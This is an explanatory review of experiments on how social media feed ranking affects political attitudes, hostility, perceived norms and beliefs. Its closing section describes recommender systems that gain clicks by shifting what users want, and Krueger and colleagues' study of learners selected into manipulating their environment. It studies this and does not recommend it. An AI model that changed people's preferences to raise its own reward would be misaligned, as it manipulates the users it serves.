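In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about politics and came back a week later to watch videos. Each started with an assigned video, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched and two the other. For the rest, three took the same side and one the other, which is more slanted than YouTube's own recommendations. After watching up to five videos, participants answered the political questions again. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole by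 showing people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed at one level or became steadily more extreme.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site. They had no substantial effect on opinions about the two policies, on hostility between parties or on trust in the media. The first video did affect the opinions of political moderates, so the experiments could detect persuasion. This makes the lack of a substantial effect from the recommendations more informative.

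But the slanted system changed people's viewing only a little. Suppose someone picks recommendations at random. With three of the four options on the same side as the last video, the chance that the t-th video they choose is on the same side as the very first one is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2)ᵗ.

A person choosing at random has a 75% chance of picking a video on the original side first, 62.5% on the second choice and close to 50% by the fourth, because each time the person switches sides, the system starts recommending the other side. Over four choices, this averages about 2.5 videos on the original side, compared with 2 under balanced recommendations. Real viewers don't choose at random, and those who stick to one side would see a bigger difference. Even so, the treatment amounts to perhaps one extra video on one topic.

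The sessions were also short, averaging 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on small groups of susceptible people. Their result is good evidence against the idea that a session of slanted recommendations radicalises the typical viewer. They also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, in which nudging more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news changed what they watched but didn't change their opinions.

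### Reconciling the results

The experiments' results are mostly consistent. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on affective polarization in either direction. The exception is the shift in opinion among people who switched X's algorithm on, a change that no other trial here tested on a real platform.

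The most obvious difference between the trials is therefore which feed participants were using at the start. Almost everyone in the Meta trials had used a ranked feed for years, so those trials could have missed an effect that came early and lasted. The X trial is direct evidence that this can happen, but it is a single trial, its key comparison involved 1,206 people who had opted out of the default feed, and nobody has repeated it on Facebook.

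The platforms also differ in how much politics they contain. Politics made up about 7% of posts for the median Facebook user in 2020, and nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. The two studies classified posts differently, but that can't fully explain such a large gap. A change in ranking on X affects far more political posts, so it has more chances to change opinions.

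The choice of outcomes could also explain some of the disagreement. The Meta trials focused on polarization, the distance between the two sides, while the X trial also measured which way opinion moved. Suppose liberals average 3 and conservatives 7 on a scale where 10 is the most conservative. If a feed moves everyone half a point to the right, the averages become 3.5 and 7.5, but the distance is still 4, so a study of polarization would find no effect. Views on a current investigation or a foreign leader are probably also easier to change in seven weeks than feelings about the two parties, which may have formed over decades. Even so, experiments that reorder hostile posts have shifted those feelings slightly.

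The results also depend on when the studies ran. In the autumn of 2020 Americans heard about the election everywhere and most had made up their minds, so a feed could do little to persuade them. The summer of 2023 was quieter, and the Trump investigations were producing new events for people to form a view on. Facebook's ranking in late 2020 was also unusual because of the emergency measures. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) used more than five million posts from 40 news organisations to study how Meta later pushed news and politics further down the feed. X has also replaced its ranking model since 2023, so neither set of results describes the feed that people see on these platforms today.

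A longer version of the X trial could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would move chronological users to the algorithmic feed for several weeks, then return a random half to the chronological feed and ask some of that half to unfollow the accounts they had added. If opinions drifted back only among people who unfollowed the new accounts, Gauthier and colleagues' explanation would be right. If opinions stayed where they were in every group, the algorithm would have changed people's minds in a way that no longer depended on the feed.

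## What happens when feeds are re-ranked to reduce hostility

Meta's trials reordered whole feeds or demoted everything from like-minded sources. Two later experiments used browser extensions to re-rank posts by tone instead, and both found small changes in how people felt about the opposing party.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people see fewer or more posts that express hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users let researchers rearrange their feeds as part of a ten-day study. Everyone kept their normal feed for the first three days.

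The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, explains how the extension works. When someone opens the For You feed, X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts. The extension catches the batch before the page displays it and passes the text to the researchers' server. There, a small language model picks out the political posts in about half a second. A larger one, GPT-3.5, checks each of those for eight signs of hostility:

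- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
- opposition to working with the other party
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with opponents
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

The server then returns the posts in a new order. The whole process adds about three seconds when the feed first opens. The control groups' feeds also went through the server but came back in their original order, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

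A post with at least four of the eight signs counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds met this threshold, or 10.6% of everything they saw. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts down by

places moved = position × number of signs × 10.

A post in third place with five signs would drop 150 places. The median participant saw only 94 posts a day, so most people would never reach it. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%. In *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, Chenyan Jia, one of the lead researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. For most readers, though, a drop of 150 places has nearly the same effect as removal.

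The other experiment added hostile posts from the feeds of participants who supported the same party, and exposure rose by 23%. The table shows the differences from the control groups, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
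| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Each change in warmth after the study is only just statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two experiments had separate control groups, and the changes went in opposite directions, as predicted. The two treatments' effects differ by 4.6 degrees, with a standard error of about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand.

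At the baseline rate, the average participant saw about 17 hostile posts a day, so one experiment removed about 15 a day and the other added about four. The effects may have been similar despite this difference partly because the added posts were more extreme, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* points out. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the effects were the same size.

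The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the study, so they were probably short-lived. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Two computer scientists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* disagree about how this finding fits with Meta's null results. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo says it appears to contradict them. Walter Quattrociocchi thinks it helps to reconcile them, because changing the political balance of a feed may do little while changing its hostility does more. Quattrociocchi's reading is more convincing, since the trials tested different things. The amount of politics in the feeds may also matter.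 About 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw was political, far more than on Facebook in 2020, partly because the team excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political.

The sample also left out independents and people who used X only on their phones. The researchers measured attitudes the day after the study ended, so the effect could have faded within a week. In *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello told Scientific American that such effects might fade or build up over time.

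### Ranking for agreement across groups

A platform can promote posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, instead of pushing hostile posts down. This is called bridging-based ranking. X's Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts, uses the idea to choose which notes to show, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments.

A small example shows how it differs from ranking by overall popularity. Suppose a platform has two Democrats for every Republican, and people rate posts from 1 to 5. Democrats give one post a 5 and Republicans give it a 1. Both groups give another post a 3.

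| Post | Average rating | Lower of the two groups' ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loved by one side | (2 × 5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 3.7 | 1 |
| Acceptable to both | 3 | 3 |

The one-sided post ranks first by average rating but second by lower rating. Ranking by the lower rating gives writers who want to reach the top a reason to consider how their posts will sound to opponents. However, an accurate report of wrongdoing by one party may rank badly because it annoys that party's supporters.

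### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, judged by a panel of academics. They tested three of the entries, plus two they chose themselves, on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025.

**Uprank Bridging** reorders posts and comments by how much compassion, curiosity, reasoning, respect, personal experience and common ground they express, as scored by Perspective, Google's software for rating comments. It favors writing whose style might appeal across groups, but doesn't measure who approves of it.

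**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** uses the same scores but subtracts points for hostility:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity.

Divisive persuasion includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. Suppose a well-argued but angry post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for divisive persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity. Subtracting half of each of the last two scores from the first gives a total of 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.2. A milder post that scores 0.4 for bridging and zero for the other two would total 0.4, so it would rank above the angry post here but below it under Uprank Bridging.

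**Diverse Approval** comes closest to the example in the table. It replaces political posts with ones that a language model predicts both Republicans and Democrats will find valuable. The model scores each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and a post needs at least a 3 for both. These scores are estimates of the average partisan's view, and the team didn't systematically check them against real people's ratings.

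**Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that go against expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The idea is that people dislike their opponents partly because they overestimate how extreme and how alike those opponents are.

**Add News** inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets that match the user's interests, without removing any posts. The added stories make up as much as 15% of the feed. A quarter come from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

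### What changed and what didn't

The 0.027 SD fall in the index of affective polarization, which includes the 1.5-degree change on the feeling thermometer, is for all five rankings combined. The next table gives the results for each ranking, with a dagger marking those significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
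|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Of the five rankings, only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had a significant effect on polarization individually. The trial was too small to tell the rankings apart, so this doesn't show that those two work best.

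The evidence for the overall effect is moderate. The index result has a standard error of 0.012, so if the rankings had no effect, a result that large would occur about once in forty trials. The 1.5-degree change isn't significant at the 5% level on its own. The team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten unrelated outcomes there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach that level by chance. In the result's favour, polarization was the main target of four of the five rankings, and the estimates for all five are in the same direction.

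The new rankings had no significant overall effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people rose slightly. The effect on news knowledge may have differed by party, since people who weren't Democrats did 0.15 SD worse on the news quiz with the new rankings while Democrats did about as well as before. The team tested many subgroups, so this difference could be due to chance.

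Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. This figure comes from an index based on whether people said they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the rankings may have replaced posts people valued, though this last reason can't apply to Add News, which didn't replace any posts.

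### Does a less hostile feed cost a platform time?

Platforms have a commercial reason to leave hostile posts where they are. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and angry reactions. Tom Stafford writes in *Another algorithm is possible* that earlier attempts to change feed algorithms tended to reduce engagement, and that companies settled on similar algorithms for a reason.

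Evidence from X is mixed on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces engagement. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. Both versions cover the same 1,256 people, so the change must come from the analysis. The preprint also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If so, a platform could promote moderate political posts over hostile ones without losing many reactions.

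Stray and colleagues report that their rankings cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32. Participants used X on their computers for only about three minutes a day, so the increase is about 11%. The researchers don't know why X differed from the other two. They conclude that a platform may be able to reduce polarization without losing engagement.

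The increase in time spent on X is somewhat uncertain. The reported figures for all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two Perspective rankings alone, possibly because the other three started a month later and the statistical model compares people by start date. A simple average of the five rankings gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval, the ranking based most directly on approval from both sides, reduced time on X by about a sixth. The extension also changed three platforms at once, so some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook, and a company that changed only its own feed might get a different result.

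A third experiment, on the social network Bluesky, also measured enjoyment. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers could test theirs directly on the platform. They assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds around the 2024 election, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*. The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed designed to diversify what people saw reduced their exposure to toxic posts without reducing their enjoyment. Together with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, this suggests that a calmer feed need not be less enjoyable, but that the effect depends on how posts are ranked.

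### Would the effect be larger across a whole platform?

Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, expects it would. The project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives three reasons: the extension didn't work on phones, less polarized people share less polarizing material, and creators would adapt to a ranking that rewarded different posts.

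The point about phones is the strongest. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites with the extension running. About half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so the new rankings affected less than a tenth of those people's reported use. Multiplying the effect by ten would be a mistake, though, because a rough comparison with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment gives no sign that the effect grows in proportion to time. Their participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, about five times as long, and their feelings towards the other party changed by 2.1 degrees, compared with 1.5 degrees in the longer trial. The comparison is rough because Piccardi and colleagues' treatment lasted only a week and the 1.5 degrees measures the gap between the parties.

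There is less evidence that re-ranking one person's feed affects other people. Nobody has measured how far a change in that person's feelings would spread through the posts they share. Stray and colleagues cite research in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing posts. But in the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, according to Northwestern University. People's own posts may therefore change slowly, if at all.

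Creators would probably adapt more. Some might write more fairly about their opponents, as Stray hopes, but others might learn to make the same attacks in language that the software scores as compassionate.

A platform-wide change would also reach people unlike those in the trial. The team screened about 255,000 people, and only 3.7% made it into the final sample. Dropout was similar across the groups, so this selection mainly limits how far the result generalises.

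The sample's leftward lean seems to have had little effect on the polarization estimate. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, but the estimated fall in polarization was 0.026 SD for Democrats and 0.032 SD for everyone else, so an evenly split sample would have given nearly the same estimate. Politics made a clearer difference to user experience, which got worse mainly among Democrats.

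The rankings also may not work equally well on every platform. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the trial, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. But when the researchers excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect was the same as in the full sample, so the smaller fall in the first group may be due to chance.

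### Do changes this small matter?

Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-degree change on X to three years of change in Americans' feelings. This comparison makes the change sound larger than it would feel to any one person. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on average, and the new rankings would reduce that gap to about 39 degrees.

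The best reason to care about such a small change is that a platform could apply it to everyone at little cost and keep it in place. An earlier Facebook trial also reduced polarization, by 0.96 degrees among people who subscribed to news outlets from the other political side.

The project's announcement goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding. The trial's last survey took place while the rankings were still running, three to four months after they started for most participants, so it can't show whether the effects would outlast the rankings or keep growing.

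Even a larger reduction in affective polarization might not help democracy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find little connection between affective polarization and support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Their own trial lowered polarization without changing support for violence. About half of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly an improvement than feeling warmer towards the other one.

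Any platform that demotes hostile posts has to decide what counts as hostile. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds met the threshold, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. A platform using the same threshold would therefore demote a somewhat larger share of the political posts Republicans see, and some Republicans would probably call that bias even if the software applied the same rule to every post.

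Letting users choose their own ranking would avoid part of this problem. Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps pick from a range of such feeds. But the people who choose a less hostile feed may be those who already avoid political fights. The experiments assigned feeds at random, so the average effects they found may not apply to people who choose for themselves.

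## How ranking affects what people think is good, true or common

The political trials measured how people feel about parties and policies. People also use star ratings, like counts and the order of results on feeds and search pages to judge whether a song is good, whether a claim is likely to be true, or what everyone else thinks. Much of the research on this predates TikTok, and most of it took place in laboratories or on sites that researchers built.

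### Anchoring on a displayed rating

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested whether a recommender's predictions act as anchors, which are numbers that pull people's own estimates towards them. They asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films, this time with a predicted rating on the screen that was sometimes deliberately wrong. People tended to move their ratings towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate, but they could also detect when a system was manipulating its predictions.

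Someone who saw a film years ago may be unsure what they thought of it, so a predicted rating can influence them. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues therefore ran laboratory experiments in which people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports that the displayed ratings still pulled people's own ratings towards them, in proportion to how much the displayed ratings had been distorted. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the displayed rating as information rather than just repeating it.

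In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), randomly assigned recommendations also changed how much people would pay for digital songs, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Each extra star raised the price people would pay by 10–15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management. At that rate, two undeserved stars would raise what someone would pay from 50 cents to 60 or 65. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing recommendations graphically distorted people's ratings less than showing them as numbers, but no design removed the bias completely.

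The recommender system then uses anchored ratings as data. Suppose every viewer would privately give a film 3 stars, but the first rating is a 4, and each later viewer moves 30% of the way towards the displayed average. After 100 ratings, the average would be about 0.04 stars too high, compared with 0.01 if viewers ignored it. Anchoring makes an early error last longer, but the error still fades as long as people keep watching the film. An error can last much longer if a low rating stops people from watching.

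*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an experiment on MovieLens, a live film site, that randomised which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommending a film increased viewing more than just making users aware of it did, partly because the recommendation changed what they expected of it.

### Songs that became hits by chance

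*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, the classic experiment on popularity. Its 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some chose without any information about what others had done. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate copies of the site, each of which showed how often its earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Every copy started with no downloads, so if quality alone determined success, the same songs should have been the most popular in all eight.

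Different songs came first in different copies. A song called "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one copy and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. Seeing how popular songs were also made the biggest hits bigger.

Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from imitation and how much from position bias. Downloads also measure what people chose, which may differ from how good they thought the songs were.

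*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 people, inverted the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, and most that falsely appeared unpopular lost popularity. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

### When following other people's ratings helps

In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran an experiment with an artificial market in which each choice had a measurable value. They paid people to choose between two pop-culture quizzes and a safe alternative. Earnings from a quiz depended on how well a person did. Participants entered one at a time, in separate sequences of 30, and saw the average rating and the number of ratings left by earlier participants.

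When one quiz was easier for everyone, ratings raised earnings by steering people towards it. In another version, people under 30 tended to do better on one quiz and people over 50 on the other. Ratings then left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards the age group whose quiz had the better ratings. Which group benefited depended partly on who happened to arrive first.

Bohren and colleagues tried three remedies. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five didn't raise average earnings, and it made the outcome depend on which quiz reached five first. Showing each age group only its own ratings raised earnings, as did personalising recommendations by age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. Personalisation can therefore correct a problem that a single public score creates.

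The recommendations also had a weakness, because the researchers trained their model on people who had chosen each quiz for themselves and were probably better at it than others. Among participants who took the quiz that suited their age group, those who had followed recommendations earned less than those who had seen their own group's ratings. A commercial recommender has the same problem when it estimates how much people will enjoy a film using data only from those who chose to watch it.

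These participants knew little about the quizzes beforehand, so ratings probably matter less in markets where people can also rely on brands, reviews or friends.

### Search results about unfamiliar candidates

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments on search rankings with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for, then researched the candidates on an imitation search engine and answered again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the order varied. Some participants saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, others saw pages favouring a rival first, and a control group saw a mixture.

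Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased order could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. The percentage is the relative increase in support for the favoured candidate, so a rise from 50 to 60 supporters per 100 voters counts as a 20% shift.

In a 2017 replication, voting preferences shifted by 39%. A warning about the biased order of the search results reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. The shift was eliminated only when pages favouring one candidate alternated with pages favouring the other.

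The American participants were mostly judging candidates in an Australian election, so they knew little about them before seeing the search results. The effect was smaller in India, where people were about to vote in their own national election. Participants also searched only once, and many saw results in a far more one-sided order than a real search engine is likely to produce. Robertson's later study of real Google searches found little difference between the results shown to Democrats and to Republicans, but that doesn't rule out a bias that is the same for everyone.

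### Five ways to choose three posts

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested how the ranking of a feed affects beliefs. It used data collected in 2023, and a longer version was published under the same title in 2026.

In the first stage, 497 Americans voted on 72 short arguments, paraphrased from real posts, about six topics. They could vote each post up or down, or pass. They upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their existing view and 24% of those that didn't. Posts that were more toxic attracted more votes overall.

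In the second stage, 995 other people rated their belief about each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts and then rated it again. The researchers assigned each person to one of five rankings.

| Ranking | Posts it selected |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three of the 12 on the topic |
| Engagement | Most votes, up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's political side |
| Bridging | Most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
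| Intelligence | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own |

The "intelligence" ranking is meant to show people facts that their own side tends to overlook. The bridging rule was cruder than those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. It ranked posts only by how evenly their upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, so a post with five upvotes from each side would rank above one with 100 from liberals and 90 from conservatives.

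Three of the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. For these, the researchers measured consensus by how much the variance of people's beliefs fell. The other three were forecasts that later proved true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (it was). Here they measured two kinds of squared error, which are related:

average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of beliefs.

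Suppose two people put the chance of a record July at 20% and 80%, and the record is set. Their squared errors are 6,400 and 400, an average of 3,400. The group's average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 2,500, and the remaining 900 is the variance of the two forecasts. If both people move to 50%, their average squared error falls to 2,500, but the group's average forecast is no more accurate. A ranking can therefore improve individual accuracy on average just by making people agree.

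To compare the rankings, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from the participants who saw each one. The table shows how often a group from the bridging or intelligence ranking did better than a group from another ranking, averaged over three topics. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence: group accuracy | Intelligence: individual accuracy |
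|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence | 33% | – | – |

The bridging ranking produced more consensus than personalised engagement did, but less than the other three rankings. The intelligence ranking did better on accuracy than every ranking except ordinary engagement, which clearly beat it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence ranking improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but for engagement this is true only of the personalised version. Ordinary engagement did best on accuracy even though people rated its posts as the least civil and most emotional. One possible reason is that counting votes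 of every kind brought in arguments that each side disliked.

Burton and colleagues conclude that personalised engagement left people with less consensus and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking, even though people found its posts the most insightful. The finding about what people thought of the posts is fairly solid, but the one about accuracy is less certain. The intelligence ranking improved accuracy more when compared with random posts than when compared with personalised engagement, which suggests that random posts left people with the less accurate beliefs. Averaging over topics can produce this inconsistency, so it isn't necessarily an error.

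The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) says that small changes to an algorithm can have large effects, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Each ranking had only about 199 participants, so any two groups of 100 drawn from them share about half their members. Results vary between such groups by roughly the ordinary sampling error for that ranking. So on a single topic, a 65% chance of doing better corresponds to a difference that chance alone would match or exceed about 35% of the time. Results varied widely by topic, so some effects may be stronger than the averages.

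The standard for success was also low. The researchers counted a hypothesis as partially supported if their favoured ranking, bridging, beat any one of the other four more than 51% of the time. If all five rankings had identical effects, bridging would pass about four times in five, because it would fail only if it came last.

The experiment also measured beliefs immediately after people read three posts, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, by the University of Rochester's ROC HCI laboratory, describes other experiments in which people's beliefs often moved towards views they saw repeatedly. The laboratory suggests mixing some random posts into personalised feeds, a milder change than the fully random selection Burton and colleagues tested.

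### Mistaking the loudest people for the majority

A feed can mislead people about public opinion even if every post in it is sincere. In *The Funhouse Mirror* (2026), an interview with the Sustainable Media Center, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel said that about 10% of accounts in the US produce 97% of political posts, and that those accounts belong mostly to people at the political extremes. In a 2024 review, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror, which reflects real people but distorts their proportions.

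Feeds can make political hostility look more common than it is even without algorithmic ranking. Suppose the most active tenth of users write 97% of political posts, and 60% of them are hostile to the other party, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 15% of all users are hostile (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1), but they write about 59% of the political posts (0.97 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.1). If a ranking then gives their posts one and a half times the exposure of others, their share of what people see rises to 68%. In this made-up example, most of the gap between 15% and 68% comes from who posts and would remain in a chronological feed.

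People also misjudge how outraged individual posters are. In a 2023 study, William Brady and colleagues contacted people soon after they had tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Readers thought the tweets' writers were more outraged than the writers reported, and readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated by more. The writers may have understated their anger to the researchers, which would explain some of the difference. In follow-up experiments with constructed feeds, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to think the whole group was more outraged and hostile.

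The Bluesky experiment, which Brady also led, tested ranking on a live platform. Over eight weeks, people with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement-feed group overestimated this hostility. This is the best evidence here that ranking itself, and not just the habits of the people who post, distorts what users think others believe.

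The engagement-based feed also made people worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, but two accounts from the same university disagree about the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found these posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they overestimated it. Kellogg Insight's version is more likely to be right, because both accounts call the result unexpected, and it would hardly be surprising if seeing more toxic posts made people think others accepted them. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which make readers think that everyone disapproves.

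The third feed in the experiment reduced the influence of the most extreme users, and people who used it judged the norms about toxic posts more accurately. Kellogg Insight says that this feed made no decisions about content. If that is right, the improvement supports the idea that a few loud accounts cause much of the distortion. But according to Northwestern University, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the improvement could have come from the reduced influence of extreme users, from fewer toxic posts, or from both. Bluesky's users also lean left, so misperceptions may differ on platforms with a different political mix.

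## How feeds change users, creators and networks over time

Most experiments so far have lasted days or weeks and changed the feeds of a small share of users while the rest of the platform stayed the same. But over years, recommendations may alter what users want, creators learn which posts get attention, and the posts people share influence whom others follow. These changes affect the behaviour that platforms log as training data, and therefore later recommendations.

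### When changing the user pays

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system has shown them. The term covers welcome discoveries as well as manipulation, so it includes someone who comes to love chess after an app suggests a few chess videos.

A system that aims only for the next click has no incentive to change anyone's tastes, though it may do so by accident. A system that plans ahead can gain from it. Suppose a user clicks on 20% of moderate political items and 10% of extreme ones, but seeing ten extreme items would raise the click rate on later extreme items to 40%. Over 100 items, the two policies earn

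moderate items only: 100 × 0.2 = 20 clicks

extreme items only: 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.4 = 37 clicks.

The extreme policy is one click behind after ten items and catches up after 15, so a system that plans fewer than 15 items ahead will keep showing moderate ones. Many planning algorithms instead use a discount factor γ, so that a click on each item counts γ times as much as a click on the item before it. With no limit on the number of items, the extreme policy has the higher discounted total if γ¹⁰ is greater than 1/3, or γ is above about 0.90.

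Even with a smaller shift than in this example, the extreme policy would still earn more clicks over 100 items if the click rate rose from 10% to only 22%. An algorithm can arrive at this order just by selecting for clicks, without anyone programming in a preference for extreme items.

### Experiments on simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender that has to predict clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Changing its users may mean altering people's interests or driving away those whose interests are hard to guess.

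Making a system short-sighted may not be a reliable safeguard, as Krueger and colleagues showed with a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but a whole point less in the next. Learners trained only on the current round's score should therefore defect, and with ordinary training they nearly always did. The researchers then trained many of them in parallel, regularly replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large groups trained this way often came to cooperate. The selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had left them in a good position, even though no single learner planned ahead.

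Something similar could happen at a company without anyone intending it. If engineers test many short-sighted rankings and keep whichever has the best retention after six months, they are also selecting for long-term effects on users.

In a toy news recommender, the same selection method improved predictions faster, but the simulated users' interests also drifted faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built in this drift by making users more interested in a topic whenever they were shown an article about it. The result therefore shows that a training method can speed up such a shift, but it isn't evidence about how easily real people's interests change. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions, which worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

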